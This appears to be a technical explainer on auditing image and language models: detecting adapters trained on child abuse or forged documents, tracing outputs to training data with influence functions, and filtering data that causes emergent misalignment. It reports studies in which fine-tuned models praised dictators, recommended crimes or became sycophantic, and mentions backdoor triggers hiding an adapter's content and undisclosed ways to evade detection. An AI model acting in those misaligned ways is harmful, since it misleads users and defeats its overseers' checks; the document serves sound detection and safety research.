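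Zewe, in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, describes this as "100 percent accuracy", which holds only for the CSAM adapters. There were also few of them. At 95% confidence, finding 18 out of 18 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 85%, and finding 74 out of 74 with a rate as low as 96%.

A more serious concern is that the CSAM adapters came from a different source than the others. If their makers also used different software or different versions of the base model, the classifier may have partly learned to recognise those differences. The controlled experiment makes this less likely but cannot rule it out, especially for SDXL, where Gaussian probing picked up some differences between image collections.

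False positives would also burden a platform. CivitAI reports that its users train hundreds of thousands of adapters in a single month. Suppose a platform receives 200,000 a month, of which 200 are trained on CSAM. A detector that finds all 200 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce about 2,000 false flags, so only 9% of its flags would be correct. Staff without authorisation could not lawfully check a flag by generating pictures, so they would have to rely on other evidence about the uploader and the file, or pass the case to an organisation with the necessary powers.

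### Reading the adapter's weights

The second method examines the model's weights without running it. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute first checked how much a platform could learn from what uploaders disclose. Only 21% of the 63,288 adapters they collected came with a detailed training record, and an uploader can write anything in a description. The weights are harder to misrepresent because the adapter needs them to work.

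An adapter adds ΔW = BA to a weight matrix. Singular value decomposition rewrites any such update as a sum of simple pieces, with the strongest first:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one input direction v and pushes the layer's output along one direction u, with strength σ. The method uses the output direction of the strongest piece, u₁, called the leading left singular vector.

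Africa and colleagues justify this choice with a model in which the update has only one piece:

ΔW = γwaᵀ, so ΔWx = γ(a·x)w

Here a is the cue that the subject is relevant, w is what the adapter adds to the output in response, and γ is the strength. Take γ = 1, a = (1, 2) and w = (3, 4). The input (1, 0) adds (3, 4) to the output, and (0, 1) adds (6, 8). The input (2, −1) contains no cue and adds nothing. Every addition lies along (0.6, 0.8), which is u₁. The sign of u₁ is arbitrary, so the software aligns it across adapters. Doubling γ doubles the additions but leaves u₁ unchanged.

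Training could plausibly produce such an update. If pictures of one subject keep pushing a layer's output in the same direction, the small adjustments add up to a matrix close to γwaᵀ. Even if the match is imperfect, u₁ can stay close to w. If γwaᵀ has strength τ and the rest of the update has a smaller strength ε, the sine of the angle between u₁ and w is at most ε/(τ − ε). When ε is a fifth of τ, the angle is less than 15 degrees.

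For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method takes u₁ from each of 16 matrices in the layers through which the prompt influences the picture. It joins these vectors into a list of 12,480 numbers and passes the list to a simple classifier. The calculation needs only a CPU.

It also avoids a legal question that Gaussian probing may raise. Suriyakumar told Zewe that the team never runs the model "all the way to the end", but Africa and colleagues ran the full 30 denoising steps when they reproduced the method. A fully denoised latent state needs only one decoding step to become an image, so a court might conceivably treat it as one.

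### How well the weights reveal the subject

Africa and colleagues trained 957 lawful adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on seven categories: faces of different ages, groups of related species, birds, scenes, objects, textures and satellite images of land. The faces were synthetic and came from a single dataset, so the age classifier could not succeed by recognising an image's source. The researchers also ran Gaussian probing on the same adapters. The table gives AUROC averaged over the categories in each task.

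| Task | Leading singular vectors | Gaussian probing |
|---|---|---|
| Child, youth or adult faces | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Biological genus | 0.987 | 0.860 |
| Seven categories of subject | 0.976 | 0.986 |

Combining the two methods raised the score on the seven categories to between 0.993 and 0.995, so each detects something the other misses. The comparison may be unfair to Gaussian probing, because Africa and colleagues recorded activations at only one point in the network, while Suriyakumar and colleagues needed several layers for the best results.

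The results passed several checks. With shuffled labels, the score fell to 0.50, and the vectors did not reveal an adapter's learning rate or rank. But the classifier did worse when it trained on bird adapters made with one dataset and was tested on bird adapters made with another. Its AUROC was 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which dataset was used for training, compared with 0.957 when it trained on both. Part of the seven-category score therefore probably reflects the source of the pictures.

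A useful screening tool must also avoid classifying irrelevant adapters with confidence. Africa and colleagues ran the age detector on 627 adapters for birds, scenes, textures and other unrelated subjects. Its highest class probability averaged 0.367, barely above the 0.333 of an even split between the three ages, and never exceeded 0.7. With zero errors in 627 cases, the error rate is below about 0.5% at 95% confidence. At that upper limit, 200,000 uploads could still produce 1,000 false flags, and a real platform would receive harder cases than textures and satellite pictures.

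The team then trained 270 adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces, with between 10% and 90% children. The detector had been trained only on unmixed adapters, but its child score rose steadily with the share of children, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean the same order). However, the score passed the halfway mark only at about 55% children. The detector would usually miss an adapter trained on 20% children if that mark were the threshold.

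Each detector works for only one base model. Only 4% of the adapters in the survey were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so most screening would need detectors for other models. The team built detectors for SDXL and for FLUX.1-schnell, a relative of FLUX.1-dev, and got AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.978 on age.

Every adapter in the main benchmark had a single subject, but real ones may have several. Because u₁ describes only the strongest change, it can miss a weaker second subject. Age remained partly detectable in adapters that hid it behind a backdoor trigger, with an AUROC of 0.96 for children. But the researchers also found two moderately effective ways to avoid detection, and withheld the details.

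### What proxy concepts can show

Africa and colleagues tested their method only on proxy concepts, which are lawful, harmless substitutes for a concept that researchers cannot lawfully study. They used apparent age in place of the child-related part of CSAM. Creţu and colleagues likewise used a child wearing glasses as a proxy in their filtering experiment, and adult pornography was a similar proxy in the controlled test of Gaussian probing.

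A proxy experiment is informative if the proxy resembles the real target in the way that matters for the method. This method assumes that training on one kind of picture leaves a consistent direction in the weights. That held for faces, species and textures, so it probably holds for abuse images too. A detector trained on the proxy is much less certain to respond correctly to them.

The age detector checks only for children, not for sexual content, so it would also flag an adapter trained on school portraits. A platform could add a second detector for sexual content and look for adapters that score high on both. But high scores on both would not prove that an adapter was trained on CSAM, because its maker might have used adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children.

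The mixtures in the mixture experiment varied the share of children, but none contained sexual content, so the experiment tested only the proxy. Africa and colleagues seem to overstate the result when they treat it as direct evidence that detectors trained on proxies can work on real targets.

A method that does well on a proxy can also do worse on the real target. In Suriyakumar and colleagues' tests, raw weights separated adult from harmless adapters about as well as Gaussian probing did, but their AUROC was only 0.68 to 0.87 when one of the classes was CSAM. The team attributes this to the small number of CSAM adapters. The singular-vector method may work better with few examples, since it reached an AUROC of about 0.87 with three adapters per category and 0.97 with 80. An authorised organisation could check this by running it on real CSAM adapters. Until then, there is better evidence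 that Gaussian probing can detect CSAM, even though it scored lower on age.

Adapters that forge identity documents would be easier to audit for, because an auditor could train adapters on specimen passports, which are close to the real target, and compare them with adapters trained on library cards and printed forms.

### Why the share of harmful data matters

The methods work best when most of an adapter's training pictures are of the kind the auditor is looking for. Africa and colleagues tested smaller shares by adding faces to training sets of unrelated pictures. Using the adapters' weights, they distinguished adapters trained with faces from those trained without them with an AUROC of 0.80–0.88 when faces made up 5–10% of the pictures, and 1.00 when they made up 50%. The result at 5–10% is too weak for a platform to act on alone, and a few children among many adults would probably be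 harder to detect than a few faces among unrelated pictures.

Fine-tuned language models show a similar pattern. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces in activation differences*, ran a model before and after fine-tuning on the same unrelated text and subtracted the activations:

d = average of (h_after − h_before)

The difference d between the fine-tuned and base models' activations revealed the topic of the fine-tuning data, even on unrelated text. Random text plays much the same role here as random noise in Gaussian probing. When the researchers added d to the activations, the model wrote text resembling the fine-tuning data. But these traces largely disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into that data.

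A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a share p of the training examples favours shifting an activation by s, and the rest favour no shift. If the model can only apply the same shift d to every input, and the penalty is the squared error, training minimises

p(s − d)² + (1 − p)d²

The minimum is at d = ps. If all the data is about one topic, the model makes the full shift everywhere, because no example penalises it. If 5% of the data is about the topic, the shift is a twentieth as large. A real model can also learn to make the shift only when the topic comes up. A comparison on unrelated text would then miss the content, even though the model had learned it.

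Base models are an extreme case of mixing. The 3,226 suspected entries in LAION-5B make up about 0.00006% of the dataset. The 5–10% share in the face experiment is roughly 100,000 times higher. Because the suspected images are spread among billions of others, there is no reason to expect them to determine the strongest direction in the weights or to shift the average response to noise. The problem is their low proportion rather than their number, since the median adult adapter in Suriyakumar and colleagues' CivitAI sample had only 590 training pictures.

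Base models also lack a suitable starting point for comparison. An adapter's update is separate from the model it modifies, but a base model usually starts from random weights, so its update contains everything it has learned. Training a classifier would also be difficult because it would need many comparable base models, labelled by whether they contain the content. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that scale and the shortage of labelled examples are bigger obstacles for base models, and Zewe reports that they hope to study these models next.

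The data protection authority's auditor cannot yet use either method to determine whether a generator trained on CommonPool absorbed the passports in it. A harmless result for a base model would be very weak evidence that its dataset contained no illegal images, since the method would probably give the same result if there were a few thousand.

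## Tracing a model's output to training examples

Suppose the data protection authority's auditor prompts the image generator for "an official document" and gets a readable passport page. The auditor cannot use probes or dictionary features to find which of CommonPool's images led the generator to draw it. Training data attribution is meant to identify those images by scoring every training example for how much it contributed to a given output.

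### The ideal experiment and its cost

The direct way to measure one example's influence is to retrain the model without it, which researchers call leave-one-out retraining. Doing this for every example in CommonPool would take 12.8 billion training runs, and even a single run would be hard to interpret. Training involves chance, such as in the order of the examples, so two models trained on identical data differ a little. The effect of one passport among billions could easily be smaller than that difference.

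Leave-one-out retraining can also miss examples that matter only as a group. If the dataset contains eight copies of a passport, deleting one may change nothing because the generator can still learn to reproduce the passport from the other seven. An auditor who tested each copy separately would conclude that none mattered, even if deleting all eight would stop the generator from reproducing the passport.

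### A formula in place of retraining

An influence function uses the finished model to estimate how retraining without a given example would change it. It calculates the effect of giving that example slightly less weight, then scales the effect up to full deletion. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted the idea from statistics to neural networks in 2017.

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z for a model with weights θ. Training looks for the θ that minimises the average loss J(θ) over all N examples. If z gets a small extra weight ε, training minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. At the minimum the slope is zero:

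∇J(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives the rate at which the best weights move:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Now let f(θ) measure the behaviour in question, such as the log-probability of an output. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate −∇f(θ)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, θ). Each example has weight 1/N in the average, so deleting z means setting ε = −1/N:

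predicted change in f = (1/N) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The last factor, the training gradient, shows which way the example was pulling the weights. The first, usually called the query gradient, shows which weights the output depends on. The inverse Hessian between them converts the pull into a change in the weights. Where the loss curves steeply, the other examples hold the weights in place, so removing one example hardly moves them. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a pull of 1 in each direction moves the weights by 0.1 in the first and 10 in the second.

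A model with a single weight, θ, shows how accurate the formula is. If the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each example x is ½(x − θ)², the best θ is the mean, 4, and the curvature is 1. The gradient of the loss on the example 10 is then 4 − 10 = −6. If f is θ itself, its gradient is 1, and the formula predicts that deleting 10 changes f by ¼ × (−6) = −1.5. The true change is −2, because the mean of the remaining examples is 2.

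The prediction is too small because the formula uses the curvature from before the deletion. Removing 10 leaves three examples and lowers the curvature to ¾, so θ changes by −1.5/0.75 = −2. With a million examples, this error would almost disappear. A second error arises when f is curved. If f is the loss on a query of 9, the formula predicts that deleting 10 raises the loss by 7.5, but it actually rises by 12, from 12.5 to 24.5.

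The derivation also assumes that training has reached a true minimum, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that neural networks usually violate these assumptions, and that the standard fixes make the formula estimate something other than the effect of leaving one example out.

### Making the calculation affordable

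For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries, so nobody can compute it in full. The most common approximation for language models is EK-FAC, which handles each layer separately. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, set out the steps. If a layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W, the gradient for W is δaᵀ, where δ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The method treats a and δ as statistically unrelated, which gives

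H_W ≈ A ⊗ S, with A = average of aaᵀ and S = average of δδᵀ

The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of A multiplies a full copy of S. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, its part of the Hessian has 10¹² entries, but A and S have only a million each. This approximation is called K-FAC. EK-FAC corrects it by re-estimating the curvature along each main direction from real gradients.

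The auditor still needs a gradient for every training example. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee needed about two hours on eight data-centre chips to score 25,000 documents for a language model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, scoring CommonPool would take about 8 million chip-hours, though a smaller image generator would need less.

TracIn leaves out the Hessian and follows the course of training instead. One step of gradient descent on z, with learning rate η, changes the weights by −η∇L(z, θ). The loss on a query q therefore falls by about η times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these products over versions of the model saved during training:

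score(z, q) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(q, θₜ)·∇L(z, θₜ)

More elaborate trajectory methods also estimate how later training changes each push. For example, if the curvature is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, each later step shrinks the push by a tenth, so about 12% of it is left after 20 steps.

TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that shortens it from perhaps billions of entries to a few thousand. This projection roughly preserves dot products between gradients and makes it feasible for TRAK to correct for curvature. An auditor can store the shortened gradients and reuse them for each new query.

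The newest approach trains a small model to imitate the scores. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) computed gradient similarities for a sample of examples and queries, then trained a text encoder to reproduce their ranking through the similarity of its embeddings. The encoder scored examples 35 times as fast as a gradient method run on the target model. In a search for 66 toxic examples among about 10,000, it did almost as well as LESS, which compares the gradients of adapter weights, and took about six minutes including setup, compared with 80 for LESS. But it performs significantly worse on kinds of data missing from its own training, so an auditor looking for rare content would have to include similar content in the sample, which requires knowing roughly what to look for.

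### Attribution for image generators

The same formulas apply to diffusion models, with two complications. First, the training loss on an image depends on the noise level and the random noise drawn, so the image's gradient has to be averaged over many draws, and some noise levels can dominate the average. Second, the probability of a generated image is hard to compute, so researchers usually use the denoising loss on that image as f.

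That loss covers the whole image. If the generator draws a passport on a wooden desk, the highest-scoring training images may be pictures of desks. Some of the methods cited in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) therefore attribute a single region or concept.

Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues reverse the calculation by fine-tuning the generator to forget the generated image, then looking for the training images on which its loss has risen most. This works because the product of gradients in the formula stays the same when the training example and the query swap places. The method needs only the loss on each training image, not the gradient. Most recent large tests of attribution used language models, so they are only indirect evidence about image generators.

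### How researchers check the scores

The linear datamodeling score measures how well an attribution method predicts the results of retraining. The researcher trains new models on many random subsets of the data and records f for each model. The prediction for a subset is the sum of the attribution scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded values, so 1 means the method put all the subsets in the right order.

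In the example with four numbers, the influence scores for the mean are −0.75, −0.5, −0.25 and 1.5. Summing these scores for each of the six possible pairs ranks the pairs in the same order as their true means, which range from 1.5 for the pair 1 and 2 to 6.5 for the pair 3 and 10. The linear datamodeling score measures only this ranking, so it is 1 even though the formula underestimated the effect of deleting 10 by a quarter.

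*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this test still takes hundreds of training runs, which is infeasible for large models. A retraining test that needs less compute is to delete only the highest-scoring examples, train once more and check whether the behaviour weakens more than it does after deleting random examples. The tail-patch test, used in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), avoids retraining from scratch by training the finished model a little more on the top-ranked examples and measuring how much more likely the output becomes.

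Researchers can also plant or identify the training examples that the method should find, then count how many it finds. This test requires the fewest resources, but it assumes that the examples that look relevant are the ones that influenced the output.

### When a word search does as well

BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results, is a simple alternative to gradient methods. It scores each document by the words the document shares with the query, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for length. It uses nothing from the model. In several earlier tests on tracing facts, BM25 found the supporting documents more often than gradient methods did.

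Jiao and colleagues suspected that those tests favoured word overlap. In their own tests, they replaced names in the training documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that the supporting documents shared fewer words with the query. They also hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary chats. In a harder version, the chats included safe refusals of toxic requests. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. It gives average precision for unsafe examples, where random guessing would score below 0.01, and the share of supporting documents in the top 50 for facts.

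| Method | Unsafe examples | Unsafe examples, with refusals added | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BM25) | not tested | not tested | 0.313 |
| Similarity of the model's activations | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Similarity of gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.491 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 | not tested |

Gradients clearly beat word overlap on facts but did no better than activations, which take much less compute. On unsafe content, the attribution methods often misidentified refusals as unsafe examples, while the refusals barely affected a classifier run directly on each example. For choosing useful training data, gradients used 11 times the compute but gave the same average accuracy as BM25, 50.3%. Choosing data at random gave 49.8%.

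Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, investigated why gradient methods fail. They fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so that the model could have learned each fact only from the documents written for it. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 per fact, it found under 10%, while EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that copied the wording of the question but concerned other functions reduced TRAK's recall almost to zero. BM25 did well throughout, because the function names were rare words.

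The useful evidence was in a few tokens of each document, and averaging over the whole document drowned it out. The usual loss made this worse. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the loss is −log p, and its gradient is

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) ∇(−log(p/(1 − p)))

With cross-entropy loss, a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence counts for only a hundredth as much as it would with negative log-odds. Such a token is often the one that states the fact. Yu and colleagues switched to negative log-odds and kept only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. On one model, these changes increased the share of the right documents found by a plain gradient product from 1% to 100%.

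The change of loss also helped on a separate benchmark of real facts, where the researchers deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained. At the largest deletion, removing the documents TRAK chose reduced accuracy by 8% with the original loss and by 40% with the new one. So gradient methods have performed poorly partly because of how researchers implemented them. But the best number of tokens varied between tasks, and an auditor without known answers has no good way to choose it.

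Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether high-scoring examples contain the pattern or fact that the model's output depends on. They trained pairs of small language models, one on all the data and one without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or linked the two names in a fact. They then scored training sentences only for test items that the full model got right and the reduced model got wrong. Up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences showed the relevant pattern for items like "there are few cars", compared with at most 30% for reflexives, such as "the boy hurt himself", and 35% for facts. BM25 reached 100% on reflexives, matched the best gradient method on one other pattern and did worse on the rest.

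In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact contained only one of its two names, such as Paris without France. These may not all be errors, because the model evidently learned much of what it knew from indirect evidence. Deleting every sentence that named both, along with many that named only one, reduced accuracy on well-documented facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

A word search is a good first step when the output contains rare strings. If an image generator prints a name and a document number, for example, searching the captions and the text recognised in the training images is probably the quickest way to find the source. A word search helps less when a language model has become evasive or flattering, because no particular word identifies the examples responsible.

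The simplest approach is to search a language model's training text for passages of its output. OLMoTrace, which *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) cites as a word-overlap method, does this and shows the documents that contain those passages word for word. With a suitable index, the search can cover trillions of tokens, far more than gradient-based methods can handle. A match is easy to check and proves that the text was in the training data. However, the deletion experiment by Liu and colleagues showed that a match does not prove the model needed that document. Such tools also miss sources that the model has paraphrased.

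### Errors in the gradients and disagreement between methods

Trajectory methods don't assume that training has reached a minimum, but they have other errors. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared the methods' scores with the true effect of removing an example from a single training step. They found that the largest fixable error came from assuming the wrong optimiser. The formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most modern models are trained with AdamW, which averages recent gradients and scales the step for each weight separately. For GPT-2 at the highest learning rate tested, assuming the right optimiser raised the scores' rank correlation with the true effects from 0.37 to 0.73.

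The remaining error depends on the learning rate and on how much training follows the example. For Llama 3.2 1B, the corrected method had a correlation of 0.67 at the lowest learning rate and 0.28 at the highest. Each later step adds a little error, so examples from early in training are the hardest to trace. A passport that appeared only once in a generator's training, near the start of a long run, is close to the worst case.

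Schoenegger and Roth measured how closely 12 methods agree by applying them to 35 fine-tuned language models and having each method score 1,000 training documents. The methods relied on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from other models, or word overlap. Methods of the same type agreed moderately on the full ranking of documents, but different types agreed little, and the correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings was negligible.

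The researchers also tested how accurately one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same type. Among pairs of different types, only those combining word overlap with embeddings exceeded 65%.

Methods that disagree this widely cannot all be measuring influence, though agreement would not prove them right, since they could share an error. Such disagreement also lets someone with a stake in the result pick the method that gives the answer they want, as Schoenegger and Roth warn. An auditor should therefore choose the method before seeing any scores, and also report the results of a second method of a different type.

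### Deleting and rewriting influential examples

If high-scoring examples cause a behaviour, deleting them should weaken it. Rosser and Lee tested this on a language model fine-tuned on 25,000 documents. They chose seven behaviours, including telling users that their feelings are valid, and ranked the documents with EK-FAC, probes, activations and a language model acting as judge. Then they deleted the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model. For most behaviours, this weakened the behaviour no more than deleting random documents did. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with words like "feelings", yet deleting the top 10% did not make the model use the phrase less often.

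Refusing harmful requests was the exception. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model learned most of the other behaviours before fine-tuning, as part of an assistant's manner that almost any fine-tuning brings out. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also made the model present both sides of an issue, which supports this explanation. Their experiment used a small sample and an adapter, so full-scale training might give different results.

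Deletion works better when one identifiable group of examples, such as a planted set, is the only source of a behaviour. In one such test, half the data was harmful financial advice. The language model judge found 97% of the harmful documents and EK-FAC found 71%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Luo and colleagues compared deleting examples with rewriting them. They used EK-FAC to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for each of four language models, mainly to study whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses worked much better. OLMo2 7B originally declined 47% of the unanswerable questions. Rewriting the selected examples so that their responses declined raised this to 60–63%, while doing the same to random examples raised it to only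 50%.

The contrast was larger for refusals. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the same model scored 0.841. Deleting the examples that supposedly did most to encourage refusal reduced the score to 0.825, while deleting random examples reduced it further, to 0.806. Rewriting the selected examples so that they complied with requests reduced it to 0.416, while rewriting random examples reduced it to 0.631. The small effect of deletion seems to conflict with Rosser and Lee's success in filtering out refusal, but they deleted at least four times the share of the data and got their best results from probes and the judge.

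These results are encouraging for a developer who wants to change a model, because influence scores helped identify good places to put new content. They also give an auditor reason for caution. Rewriting adds new training data, so its success does not show that the original examples caused the behaviour. Deleting the examples tests that claim directly, and the scores did poorly on that test.

### What a high score lets an auditor claim

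Suppose one scanned passport gets the highest score for the page the generator drew. The auditor can report that, of the images scored, the scan's gradient best matched the output's under the chosen method, which makes the scan a good candidate for closer inspection. The score does not show that the generator would have drawn something else without the scan, or that the scan was the only source. If the auditor scored only a sample of the data, as Sindlinger and colleagues did, the sample may not have included the true source.

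Inspecting the candidate can make a weak claim strong. A shared name and document number would be good evidence of memorisation, whatever the score. Without such a match, the auditor would have to delete the top-scoring images as a group, retrain the model several times and compare the results with those from deleting random groups. This may be practical for a fine-tuned model or an adapter, but rarely for a base model.

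Both gradients in the influence formula limit when an auditor can use it. The training gradient requires the example itself, so attribution is impossible if the developer keeps the data secret. The query gradient requires a behaviour to explain, so an auditor who does not yet know what is wrong with a model has to find the problem first, by prompting or by using a probe or dictionary features. For child abuse images, both requirements also raise legal problems, because the auditor would have to process an illegal training image and usually an illegal output too. A method called Concept Influence replaces the output with a direction inside the model, but the auditor still has to choose the direction.

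## Tracing an internal feature to training examples

An auditor who finds a suspicious direction in a model's activations, perhaps with a probe or a dictionary feature, may want to know which training examples strengthened it. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) adapts influence functions to trace the direction, instead of a single output, back to training examples.

The Concept Influence researchers argue that a single output is often a poor query, because ordinary influence scores favour training examples that share its wording. In one case, a language model fine-tuned partly on bigoted opinions gave violent advice about revenge, in an answer that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. Ordinary influence functions picked out training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence, given a direction for "evil", picked out examples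 about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. They report that its top topic scored nearly 2,000 times higher than the top topic from ordinary influence functions. That ratio means little, because ordinary influence functions measure a change in loss and Concept Influence measures a change in an activation.

### Replacing the output with a direction

An influence function multiplies a query gradient, the inverse Hessian and a training gradient. Concept Influence changes only the query gradient. Let a(x) be the activation at a chosen layer for a test input x, and let v be the direction. The concept's strength on x is v·a(x), and the score of a training example z is

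score(z) = −∇(v·a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Both gradients are with respect to the model's weights. The minus sign makes the score positive when counting z more heavily in training would strengthen the concept. Kowal and colleagues' test inputs were the fine-tuned model's own answers that showed the trait most strongly.

This takes as long to compute as an ordinary influence function. The researchers therefore simplify it in four steps, each of which discards some information. The first replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves

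−∇(v·a(x)) · ∇L(z)

This ignores the curvature of the loss, so a gradient component in a steeply curved direction counts as much as an equal component in a flat one.

The next step removes the test input. Let J(x) be the table of derivatives of a(x) with respect to the weights, and let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the activation. By the chain rule, the score equals

−vᵀ J(x) J(z)ᵀ g(z)

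The product J(x)J(z)ᵀ, called a kernel, describes how a weight change that shifts the activation on z also shifts it on x. Replacing the kernel with the identity reduces the score to −v·g(z), which doesn't depend on x. A shift learned from an arithmetic problem then counts as if it carried over in full to a question about revenge.

The third step avoids computing g(z). Moving the activation along −g(z) makes the training answer more likely. Kowal and colleagues therefore replace −g(z) with the difference between the activation on the training answer y and the activation on the answer y′ that the model itself gives to the same prompt p:

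v · [a(p, y) − a(p, y′)]

This discards information about which parts of the activation affect the loss, so a large difference that has no effect on the model's next words counts as much as one that determines them.

Runjin Chen and colleagues had already proposed this formula, the projection difference, in 2025 for persona vectors. A persona vector is the average activation on answers that show a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), minus the average on answers that do not. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the projection difference can flag harmful training examples that content filters based on language models miss.

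The last step drops the model's own answer, and with it the comparison to what the model already does. This leaves v·a(p, y), which Kowal and colleagues call the vector filter. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8). One training answer has activation (3, 4) and the model's own answer has (3, 3.5), so the vector filter gives 5 and the projection difference is 0.4. A second training answer has (1, 2) and the model's own answer has (2, 0), so the vector filter gives 2.2 and the projection difference is 1.0. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, although the second would change the model more.

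Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 training examples. The estimates for a million assume that the time grows in proportion.

| Method | 1,000 examples | 1 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | 16 hours |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 39 hours |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 13.5 days |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 seconds | 13.4 days |

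The times for the two gradient methods don't include computing the inverse Hessian, which takes a lot of processing and memory for a large model. At the vector filter's speed, processing CommonPool's 12.8 billion entries would take about 23 years on the same hardware, or just over a week on a thousand such machines. The computing requirements would differ for an image generator, but the vector filter is the only one of these methods that seems practical for a dataset of that size.

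### Filtering data that causes emergent misalignment

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. The behaviour has little wording in common with the training examples that cause it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises how Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

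For their own tests, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on four datasets, which contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and school mathematics problems with wrong solutions. Half of each dataset was harmful or wrong, and the other half was sound. The researchers ranked the examples with each method, deleted the highest-scoring ones, retrained the model, and had a language model rate the retrained model's answers for "evil" from 0 to 100.

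On Qwen, deleting the top-scoring examples reduced the evil score substantially, and Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples often made the model more evil than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the evil score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about ten times as high after training on the selected examples.

The methods that need less compute did well when the harm was visible in the training answers, as in the medical advice and the opinions. On the mathematics problems, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. A likely reason is that a wrong sum does not look evil, so its activation has only a small component along the "evil" direction, even though training on many wrong sums affects how the model answers other questions. The vector filter omits the kernel, the term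 that would describe this effect.

The ranking of methods varied. For sycophancy, the projection difference worked best on Qwen with the opinions and medical datasets, perhaps because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic and the method subtracts the model's existing behaviour. On Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that use a direction. These datasets were also a favourable case, because half of each consisted of harmful examples from one source. Rosser and Lee's deletions mostly failed on behaviours without such an identifiable source.

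Kowal and colleagues also tested the vector filter on ordinary data from OASST1, a public collection of more than 10,000 human-written conversation trees for training assistants. About 2–3% of them are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest produced the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

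The method that needs the least compute gave the best result on real data. Some of the improvement may come from training on less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of data. All these scores are also very low on a scale of 0 to 100. Still, a developer could run the vector filter before any fine-tuning, because it needs only the original model.

### Finding the direction by comparing two models

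All these methods need a direction, but an auditor may not know what fine-tuning changed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) looked for the change by comparing features before and after fine-tuning, using a dictionary of 2.1 million features for a middle layer of GPT-4o.

1. They ran the original model and nine misaligned versions on 44 test questions.
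2. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
3. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and had a language model grade the answers.
4. They kept the ten features that most increased misalignment when raised, and confirmed that lowering them reduced it in the fine-tuned models.

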